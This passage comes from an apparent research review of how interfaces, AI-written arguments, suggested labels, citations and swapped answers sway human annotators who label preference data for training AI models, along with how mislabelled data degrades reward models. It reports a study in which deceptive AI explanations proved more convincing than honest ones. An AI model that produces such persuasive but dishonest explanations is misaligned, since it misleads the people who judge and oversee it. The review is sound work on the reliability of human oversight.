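This calculation combines ratings from separate conditions, in which each rater scored a single answer and nobody chose between the two. In a preference comparison, seeing an attack on one answer next to a defence of the other might make annotators suspicious, or it might persuade them more than either argument alone. An average lead of zero also doesn't mean people would split evenly on every question, since some correct answers might keep a large lead while others fall well behind.

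Arguments could reduce the correct answer's lead in plausibility ratings much more than they could increase it. The most helpful combination in the table, a single argument against the incorrect answer, adds about half a point to that lead, while the most harmful combination removes 1.5 to 1.9 points. One reason is that correct answers start near the top of the scale and have little room to rise.

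Replacing people with language models would have made the problem worse. Palta and colleagues gave the same material to 17 models, none newer than early 2025. When shown arguments against the correct answers and for the incorrect ones, the models rated the incorrect answers 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average. OpenAI's models reacted especially strongly to arguments against an answer, possibly because another OpenAI model had written them.

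### What showing both arguments does

Showing both arguments produced ratings close to the average of those with each argument alone, rather than restoring the original ratings. For incorrect answers, the argument in favour added about half a point and the argument against removed about half a point, so they nearly cancelled out. For correct answers, each argument lowered the rating, so neither offset the other. With both arguments shown for both answers, the correct answer's lead fell by 45% on social questions and 25% on general knowledge.

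If a model can argue for and against any answer, its arguments provide little evidence about which answer is right. Raters who treat them as evidence will tend to move toward the middle of the scale. In one question, a police officer named Aubrey has pulled over a speeding driver, and the incorrect answer is that Aubrey will want to run away. Raters scored this answer 0.8 points higher when they read the arguments for and against it, which included the possibility that the driver might become dangerous.

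Both arguments may be more useful when people don't already know the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants saw an AI's answer and judged whether it was correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and each correct judgment earned a small bonus. The figures below are derived from the paper's accuracy measures.

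| Material shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Participants who saw only the answer were close to guessing. Adding a one-sided argument made participants accept more correct and wrong answers, though the increase was larger for correct ones. With arguments on both sides, participants accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Each condition had only 25 participants and about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the percentages have sampling errors of around five points. The advantage of showing both arguments is promising but uncertain.

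In a third experiment, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. In one version, raters saw one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate, each with evidence and reasoning, and they could also search the web. They did no better or worse than unaided raters, possibly because they ignored both arguments.

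### Evidence that annotators can check

Whether attached material informs or misleads annotators depends on who writes it and why, whether it covers both sides, and whether annotators can check it. The writer's purpose matters because a dishonest explanation can be more convincing than an honest one, as *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found in an experiment with 1,192 people. Participants rated how strongly they believed news headlines before and after reading explanations from GPT-3, some of which argued that true headlines were false or that false ones were true.

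Extra material can also make preference data much better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared three ways of having people check existing preference pairs. In the first, annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. In the second, they also saw a language model's notes on the type of task, how objective or controversial it was, what users would want, and how to judge the pair. In the third, they had the notes plus search engines and AI assistants. They had to search when a task involved checking facts and have code run when it involved programming, but they could not leave the decision to an AI.

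The team then trained a reward model on the data from each setup and averaged its scores over several benchmarks.

| Annotation setup | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 71.0 | – |
| Responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With notes, tools and required checks | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators used all three setups but labeled different pairs in each, so that they could not rely on memory. Before the new labeling, reward models trained on these three sets had scored within 0.6 points of each other. The benefit of the full protocol is far larger than that, but the extra gain from notes alone, 0.7 points, is only slightly larger and may be partly due to the choice of pairs.

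The notes supplied criteria for judging the responses, while GPT-4o's arguments in the plausibility experiment supported one side. Criteria written for a specific pair can still favour one response, but search results and running code let annotators test a claim whichever response the notes might favour.

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments separate evidence from opinion more directly. They focused on 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was least confident. Unaided raters were correct on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged wrongly. Showing raters search results and exact quotations from websites raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%. The second increase was too small to be statistically clear, but the evidence did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong.

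When the display also included the AI's reasoning and verdict, raters were 86% accurate on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but significantly less accurate than without help on those it had judged wrongly. Across all 280 sentences, only the display with search results and quotations clearly improved accuracy.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference when people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. People who saw three relevant passages judged about as accurately as those who had the whole article, and worked faster. People who saw an AI's explanation also worked faster but caught fewer errors. The AI had been asked to justify every answer, although its explanations sometimes identified wrong answers as wrong.

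The benefit of evidence can disappear as annotators improve. In a later round, Jain and colleagues' unaided raters had more practice, and their accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

### Labels suggested in advance

In some systems, a model proposes a label and a person confirms or corrects it. This saves the annotator from starting from scratch, but it can also change the final label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the practice with 410 annotators, who labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the conversations were about health and vaccination in New York, and five people labeled each excerpt.

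Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When they could see GPT-4's labels, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface displayed them. Disclosing that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels without suggestions and on 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance.

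The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Unaided annotators identified 4 of 200 excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while annotators with text suggestions identified 19. Agreement between annotators, which developers often take as a sign of quality, rose because the annotators had all seen the same suggestions. GPT-4 also appeared more accurate when the team scored it against labels that its own suggestions had influenced. Its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

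These themes were partly a matter of interpretation, so agreeing with GPT-4 was not necessarily a mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with known answers. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports, but the researchers had planted errors in the figures. People corrected 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions.

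Every participant saw suggested figures, so this experiment can't show how many errors people would have made on their own. The last type of error may have been hard to recognize, but human reviewers still left most of those wrong labels in the data.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the suggested one, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The extra step made people reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not fall. A preference comparison might have a similar problem if it proposed a winner and asked for a written reason only from annotators who disagreed.

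A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, while more sceptical people caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The quality of reviewed labels therefore depends partly on the reviewers' attitudes to AI.

### Citations as attached support

People may respond to the presence of citations without checking them, even though citations seem easy to check. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 12,000 votes on answers from models that could search the web, using the same kind of regression as style control. An answer one standard deviation ahead in number of citations would win about 55% of otherwise even contests. The same lead in length would win about 58%.

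The team then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether cited pages supported the claims attached to them. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Voters therefore seemed to reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The team acknowledges that these are correlations, and the language model may have misjudged some pages.

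Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a randomized experiment on how citations affect trust. They had 303 participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, while others got links drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

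Citations increased trust even when they were random, though relevant ones increased it more. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. The ratings measured trust in a single answer rather than a choice between two, which may explain the apparent conflict with the arena result.

Participants could see a link's address by hovering over its number, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. They trusted an answer less when they had checked its links, either because doubt had made them check or because the address looked wrong. Making a source available is therefore a weak safeguard if annotators can ignore it.

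## Annotators shown the answer they did not choose

An interface can also mislead annotators about their own choices. Most people don't object when a page displays the answer they rejected and tells them they preferred it. Psychologists call this choice blindness, a term that comes from *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). In that experiment, 120 people looked at photographs of 15 pairs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked the participant why they had chosen it.

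Participants objected immediately to 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. The share was at most 26% when it included participants who mentioned a problem only later. They noticed swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Some justified their "choice" with features that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original, such as saying they chose a woman because she smiled, when the face in front of them was solemn.

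### The same trick with chatbot answers

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After half of the choices, workers saw one answer on a new page under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to give a written reason. Four of these ten pages showed the answer the worker had rejected. The pages had no A or B label, and workers could not look back at the pair.

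Workers pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%). Of the 50 workers, 39 did not point out any of their four swaps. Language models then sorted the written reasons by which answer they described, and a manual check followed.

| What the worker wrote after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that fitted the answer they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
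| A reason that fitted the substituted answer | 42 | 21% |
| Praise too vague to fit either answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case from the third group, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The worker chose an answer explaining that people had come to associate the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky, with the devil. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The worker praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness.

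Only this group, about a fifth of the cases, clearly defended an answer they had rejected. Workers who described their original choice may have typed their reason from memory without rereading the page. Someone could write "Good response. I like it" without reading either answer closely.

The pairs may also have been hard to tell apart. The workers' choices matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Either careless reading or pairs with answers of similar quality could explain this. Swaps would probably be easier to notice on professional platforms, which, as Wu acknowledges, often keep both answers on the screen.

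### Unnoticed or only unreported

People who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then revealed the swaps and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all 30. Counting these later identifications, participants caught 92% of the swaps, and they wrongly picked about 3% of the other pairs.

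Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened after swaps even when they didn't object. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen.

A second experiment with black-and-white faces gave weaker evidence that participants noticed swaps without saying so. Participants later identified 29% of the swaps they had not reported, compared with more than 80% for the photographs. Either they had missed more swaps or they could not remember which faces were involved. Nobody has run the same memory test with chatbot answers, so it is unclear which result applies better to annotation.

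Twenty of Wu's 50 workers showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Wu argues that whether workers noticed a swap makes no difference to a developer if they didn't object, because the developer receives the same record either way. That is true of the record from that task, but people who notice a swap still know which answer they preferred, so the swap should influence their later choices less.

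### When a swap would change the training data

In Wu's experiment, the swap came after the worker had clicked. The original choice was still recorded and still correct, so the 91% is not a rate of wrong labels. A swap can put a wrong label into the training data only if the platform records a later answer or the swap changes later choices.

A programming error could cause a platform to display the rejected answer when it asks annotators to confirm their choice or rate how strongly they preferred it. Annotators might not report the error, and such errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that was found only months after release, when someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. If developers trained models on annotators' written reasons, some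 of those reasons would praise the rejected answer.

Research in other fields provides good evidence that swaps can change later choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the card trick with 40 people and then had them choose from the same pairs again. Participants chose the same face both times in 93% of the unswapped pairs but only 57% of the swapped ones. When they had not detected the swap, they chose the same face only 44% of the time, so more than half the time they chose the face they had originally rejected.

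The comparison between 93% and 57% is more reliable because the experimenters decided at random which choices to swap. People may be less likely to notice a swap when they had no strong preference in the first place, and such choices would be less stable anyway. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues checked whether people had come to like the rejected face just from looking at it longer. They openly gave some participants the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. These participants repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for participants who had been led to believe they had chosen the rejected face.

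Political opinions can shift in the same way. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people mark their agreement with 12 policy statements on a tablet, which then secretly moved two of the marks to the opposite side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. When they rated those statements again a few minutes later, 73% of their answers were on the opposite side from their original ones. A week later, 41% still were, compared with 12% for statements whose marks the tablet had not moved.

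These percentages exaggerate the effect, because people were more likely to accept changes to opinions they held with less confidence. Across all altered answers, including those people corrected, opinions moved about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, and a week later they were still about 5 points from where they would otherwise have been.

Explaining an altered answer made the effect stronger. Accepting the change moved participants' opinions 17 points further than correcting it did when they only read the answer back, and 26 points further when they also had to give reasons. Asking annotators for written reasons is a common way to encourage careful work, but if the displayed choice is wrong, the request may make them more attached to that choice.

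The effect does not always last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) ran a computer version with typed explanations, and participants detected 17% of the swaps at the time. On the same day, swaps narrowed the gap in rated attractiveness between the face people had originally chosen and the one they had rejected. About two weeks later, the effect had disappeared among the 25 people who rated the faces again.

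All three studies measured later judgments of the same faces or the same policies. An annotator usually sees each pair only once, so a later change in preference would not affect that pair's label. The effect could change other labels only if it carried over to different pairs. For example, someone told they had preferred a blunt answer might start choosing blunt answers to other questions. This is plausible if people learn their own tastes partly from what they believe they have chosen, but it remains untested.

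### How reward models react to wrong labels

In another experiment, Wu measured how much damage wrong labels do. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained two kinds of reward model on each version. One was based on DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters, and the other on Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion.

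The main measure was the reward margin, the average score of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected answers in a separate set of 8,552 test pairs. Wu estimated that DeBERTa's margin halves when 16% of the labels are wrong, and Gemma's when 33% are. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, hardly changed at first. With 10% wrong labels, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points.

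Much of this difference follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose answer A would win a fraction P of comparisons, and a random share s of the labels is wrong. The recorded share of wins for A is then

P′ = (1 − s)P + s(1 − P)

This moves every win rate toward 50%, but A's stays above 50% as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The second and third columns of the table give the gap in scores that an ideal reward model would learn, calculated with the formula. The last two columns give Wu's results for DeBERTa.

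| Wrong labels | Learned gap if true gap is 1 | Learned gap if true gap is 3 | Fall in accuracy (points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.83 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 20% | 0.57 | 1.22 | 2.5 | – |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.76 | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 17.4 | 44% |

By this calculation, a gap of 3 shrinks by half when about 15% of the labels are wrong, and a very small gap shrinks by half when 25% are wrong. DeBERTa's result is within that range. Gemma's margin lasted longer than the formula predicts, and it is unclear why.

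A smaller margin is not harmful in itself. Halving every score would leave the reward model's ranking of the answers unchanged, and a developer could double the scores to restore the margin. The reversals in the last column are more worrying. DeBERTa trained with 10% wrong labels reversed the order of 11% of the test pairs compared with the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy hardly fell because nearly as many pairs changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Retraining the model on the same labels would probably also reverse some pairs.

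Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here because the test labels contain mistakes. Researchers at Anthropic agreed with the HH-RLHF annotators only about 63% of the time. If both groups made independent mistakes equally often, each would be wrong on about a quarter of the pairs. At that error rate, a measured fall of 0.9 points would correspond to a real fall of about 1.8. Wu also made the swaps in data that already contained many errors.

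Other experiments have found similar resistance to random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some training labels with random ones, some of which would be right by chance. With a quarter of the labels replaced, the reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, close to its score with clean labels. It scored 0.757 with half replaced and 0.532, near the chance level of 0.5, with all replaced.

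### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Developers use reward models to select or train other models, so Wu also tested how well the damaged ones select answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Using best-of-N selection, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks.

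Selecting answers with that undamaged model raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and at 50% selection was essentially no better than picking an answer at random. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on 50% wrong labels, gave higher scores to the answers it selected as the number of candidates grew.

Both results at 50% were inevitable, because swapping half of the labels at random leaves no information about which answer people preferred, and the highest of 64 scores will on average exceed the highest of two even if the scores are random. A developer therefore can't tell from rising reward scores whether the reward model is any good. The results at lower error rates are more informative, but another reward model judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse people would find the selected answers.

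Wu could detect the damage by comparing a reward model trained on partly wrong labels with one trained on the original labels. The two differed on a standard statistical test in 64% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were wrong, and in all of them when 20% were. This method requires a clean version of the data, which developers rarely have.

### Errors on close pairs

Real labeling errors are probably most common when two answers are close. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement among annotators. For the same reason, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested its method with simulated errors that fell mainly on pairs of similar strength.

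People also seem less likely to object to swaps when their preference is weak. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, participants reported fewer swaps of choices they had made with low confidence. In Strandberg and colleagues' study, average confidence was 56 out of 100 for the altered answers that people accepted and 70 for those they corrected.

Wu reports the same pattern in language models used as judges, but the evidence is weaker. After each of 15 models chose an answer, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. They accepted it more often when their first preference was "weak", but Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label, and a confident model can still disagree with people.

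Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins (close pairs) or the 30% with the largest (clear pairs). Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of reward model, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. With the close pairs reversed, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong, compared with 23% when the clear pairs were reversed.

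This is surprising, because the label on a close pair should carry little information. If annotators prefer A to B 52% of the time, reversing the result changes that to 48%, whereas reversing a 95% preference changes it to 5%. Wu's explanation is that close pairs drive most of a reward model's learning. In the standard loss, each comparison changes the model's scores in proportion to the probability the model had given to the losing answer. A pair the model rates as even therefore changes the scores ten times as much as one it already predicts correctly with 95% confidence. But a reversed label on that clear pair would change them nearly twice as much as the even pair does, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The result comes from one dataset and two fairly small models, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

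If it holds up, it makes presentation effects more serious, because layout and style can most easily decide the choice when the answers are close. With a position effect as strong as Copilot Arena's, a suggestion that would otherwise win 95% of the time would still win 81% of the time from the bottom position, compared with 18% for one no better than its rival. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer's lead was also largest among the annotators' weakest preferences.

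Wu's test is still harsher than an ordinary position effect, because it reversed every label in the close group. If position alone decided the closest 30% of pairs and the interface randomised the order of the answers, about half of those labels would be right by chance. That would leave errors in about 15% of the whole dataset, and they would not consistently favour any kind of answer.

If the interface always gave the better position to one kind of answer, such as the shorter one, the errors would consistently favor that kind. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a similar case by reversing labels according to length, so that shorter answers appeared better. It compared several methods of training a language model directly on preferences. One of them, Dr.DPO, includes a correction for wrong labels, but it did worse than the same basic method without the correction once 20% or more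 of the labels were reversed. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is fragile, declined more gradually.

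## Interfaces designed to move annotators toward a chosen rule

Developers can also design an interface to change annotators' choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people choose according to a rule that the training method assumes. Their participants compared short routes of a delivery van on a grid. The van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually loses a point or two per move. Because the researchers taught everyone this scoring first, they knew the goal behind each choice, which nobody knows when people compare chat answers.

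### Judging a route by its reward or its shortfall

Each route lasts at most three moves, so it often stops before the van arrives. People can judge such a route by its partial return, which is the reward collected along the way. They can also judge it by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible play:

regret = best total from the start − (reward collected + best total from the route's end)

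Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, a coin is worth 1, the destination is worth 50, and the van starts six moves away. The best total from the start is 50 − 6 = 44. On one route, the van drives away from the destination for three moves and ends on a coin, while on the other it drives straight toward the destination for three moves.

| | Detour to the coin | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
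| Best total from the route's end | 41 | 47 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

The detour's partial return is 1 point higher than the direct route's, but its regret is also 5 points higher. The Bradley-Terry model can use either partial return or negative regret as the score. Without rescaling, the model predicts that people choose the detour 73% of the time if they judge by partial return, and the direct route 99% of the time if they judge by regret.

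Most training methods assume that people judge by partial return. If people actually judge by regret, such a method will misinterpret their choices. In this example, it would treat their choice of the direct route as evidence that they dislike coins.

Someone who picks the detour and someone who picks the direct route may both want the highest final total and differ only in how they use that goal to choose between two short routes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change only how people make that choice, so they describe their method as influencing how people express preferences, not what they want.

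### A number on the screen, training, or a new question

The team tried three interventions. Each experiment had one group steered toward partial return, one steered toward regret, and a control group. The table shows how often people picked the route that the target rule ranks higher.

| Intervention | Target rule | People (steered / control) | Match in control group | Match in steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
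| Number on screen | Partial return | 64 / 50 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number on screen | Regret | 65 / 50 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, choices fitted regret better than partial return. That left more room to move people toward partial return, and the gains were larger in that direction.

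In the on-screen experiment, the interface showed each route's partial return, labeled "score", or its regret, labeled "opportunity cost". Nobody told participants to use the number. Everyone, including the control group, had already seen both quantities while learning the game, so the groups differed only in what they saw while choosing. Displaying the number raised the match by 20 to 27 points.

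Some of that gain may come from differences in the routes each group compared. The team collected the data in two rounds, and in the second round one route in every pair ended the task early. Such pairs made up about a fifth of the control group's comparisons but more than 40% of the steered groups'. If the percentages cover both rounds, this difference could explain up to 17 of the 27 points for partial return and 11 of the 20 for regret.

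Annotators do not always follow a score shown on the screen. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a robotics experiment in which five volunteers compared animations with each one's total reward displayed above it. In comparisons like the one illustrated in the paper, most people preferred the animation with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The researchers had offered the total only as a reference for ambiguous pairs, and no group worked without it, so the experiment can't show whether it still had some smaller influence on the volunteers' choices.

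Training was much more direct. Participants learned to calculate the target quantity, studied a worked example, and practised on pairs with feedback on whether their choice was correct. They also learned what to ignore, which for the partial-return group included whether the van looked likely to score more later.

In the final task, the trained groups answered "which path has the highest score so far?" or which had the highest "biggest possible final score", while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Much of the trained groups' conformity may therefore simply be people following instructions.

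People followed the rule they were trained in even when they had doubts about it. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher target quantity was better, people trained in partial return averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale, while people trained in regret averaged 6.3. Yet both groups' choices matched their rule about 75% of the time. This supports the claim that training changed how people expressed their preferences without changing what they thought was best.

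The choices of people trained in partial return fitted the regret rule worse than those of untrained people. A better understanding of the game would not explain this, because it should have made their choices fit both rules better. They had apparently learned to ignore the van's future, which they would otherwise have taken into account.

The last intervention changed only the question annotators were asked. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised the match between their choices and partial return by about 10 points, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect on the match with regret. The researchers had picked both wordings by voting among themselves on which would work best.

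The training and question experiments each collected about 450 to 500 choices per group, but from only nine or ten people. The significance tests treat these choices as independent, although one person's habits can affect 50 of them. The 22-point gain from training in partial return is probably too large to be explained by who happened to take part, but the 7-point gain from training in regret is much less certain.

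The participants were also unusually attentive, because the team excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred a route that hit a sheep to one that didn't. These checks removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment.

### Where the influence failed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' revised paper (2026) adds two follow-up experiments with ten people per group. In one, participants learned a rule in the van game and then applied it in a new spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over well, with an 86% match compared with 60% in the control group. Training in regret did not carry over, with a 73% match in both groups.

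The team suspects fatigue, because calculating regret requires people to work out the best possible play from the end of each route, and these participants had also just learned a second game. They agreed with their rule more than the partial-return group did, but they reported more difficulty concentrating (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and less confidence in their calculations, so annotators can accept a rule and still be unable to apply it reliably. The control group's choices also already matched the rule often, which left less room for improvement.

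The other follow-up added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so a good decision can have a bad outcome. Regret measures the quality of the decision, while a related rule also takes into account where the van ended up. To encourage the related rule, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" This wording did not clearly move choices toward that rule, and by the team's main statistical measure it moved them toward regret. Asking about "better decision-making", which was meant to encourage regret, again had no clear effect.

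Greater conformity also did not guarantee better training data. The researchers used each group's choices to learn a reward function, which assigns points to things such as coins and moves, and then tested how well a van performed when it maximized those points. People trained in partial return made choices that fitted that rule much better than the control group's did, but the method that assumes partial return still gave poor results when it learned from their choices.

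The likely reason is a gap in the comparisons. If two routes both last three moves, adding 2 points to every move leaves the difference between them unchanged. The choices therefore fit a game in which each move loses 1 point just as well as one in which each move earns 1 point. In the second game, the van does best by driving around forever. Pairs in which one route reaches the destination early can rule out that game. Performance improved considerably when the team added 50 such pairs, labeled by the partial-return rule.

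### The case for influencing annotators

If people don't choose the way a training method assumes they do, the learned goal can be distorted. Developers usually try to fix this by modeling human choice more realistically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue for also helping people choose the way the method assumes. Even a perfect model of human choice might be too complicated to train with, whereas a simpler rule could need less data or come with mathematical guarantees.

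Their results give this argument some support. In the on-screen and question experiments, data from the steered groups more often produced near-optimal driving than data from the control groups. The team also suggests collecting separate sets of choices under different rules, such as partial return and regret. A system would learn more from both sets than from either alone. For example, choices based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while those based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

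Accurate information about the system can help too. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between faster and more cautious driving by a simulated self-driving car. Before choosing, one group watched videos of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

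The group that saw the crash gave more cautious answers than the group that saw good driving. If we drew one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed clearly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on less confident answers could differ.

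A new belief about the car's skill could justify a new choice even if these participants' views on speed and safety stayed the same. A risky manoeuvre is a good choice only if the driver is skilled. In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with cliffs, using artificial choices based on different beliefs about its skill. The agent generally performed best when the belief was accurate. When it moved at random half the time, choices that assumed perfect control led to an average score of −8.5, compared with −7.4 for choices that assumed the correct error rate. At a 10% error rate, however, assuming perfect control worked better.

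### From routes to chat answers

The on-screen intervention transfers least well to chat answers, because their true scores can't be displayed, whereas every route on the grid has a known score. A developer could display a reward model's estimate, but that would attach a machine-generated assessment to the answer, much like the arguments and suggested labels that shifted people's judgments in other experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this intervention only as a test of how easily people can be influenced.

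Training and instructions, by contrast, are already normal practice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, an early assistant model: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When hiring annotators, they looked for people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In 2022, Anthropic instead mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

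Changing the question is the easiest of the three to try with chat answers. The choice between partial return and regret might loosely correspond to two ways of judging a chatbot's clarifying question, which gives the user little immediately but may lead to a much better answer later. Annotators could therefore choose different replies when asked "Which reply is more useful right now?" than when asked "Which reply handles the conversation better?", though the grid experiments don't show how often this would happen.

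A question can only direct people to qualities they can judge. Participants in the van-driving task could learn its rules in minutes, and the final sample included only people who learned them. Annotators of chat answers often miss errors even when asked about accuracy, as Wu and Aji's crowd workers did.

The claim that these interfaces change only how people express their preferences is also harder to defend for chat. In the grid task, the researchers set the goal and tested whether people understood it. When annotators compare advice about a family argument, their goals are unknown and may not be stable. If new instructions lead them to prefer blunter advice, researchers can't tell from the recorded choices whether the annotators are expressing an old preference more clearly, have adopted a new one, or are just following the instructions.

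### The same tools for any target

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same kinds of intervention to move people toward two rules that often conflict. The method does not require the chosen rule to be good for users. A company could train annotators to reward answers that keep people chatting, and the data might look excellent because annotators who follow a common rule tend to agree and make choices that are easier to predict.

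Dandekar and colleagues themselves warn that a developer could get the labels it wants by showing annotators only a system's successes. They propose checking whether the examples fairly represent how the system currently behaves. This check works for information about a system's abilities, but not for a rule about which answers are better, because a rule has no record of behavior to sample from.

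For rules, what the developer says the labels represent matters more. Coyne says annotators can extend the designers' own judgments, provide independent evidence, or have the authority to decide on the public's behalf. Training people to copy the designers makes sense in the first case, and Coyne considers it a reasonable way to settle matters of style. But Coyne calls it "responsibility laundering" if the company then presents the results as the independent judgment of experts or the public, because the company appears to hand over responsibility for decisions it largely made itself.

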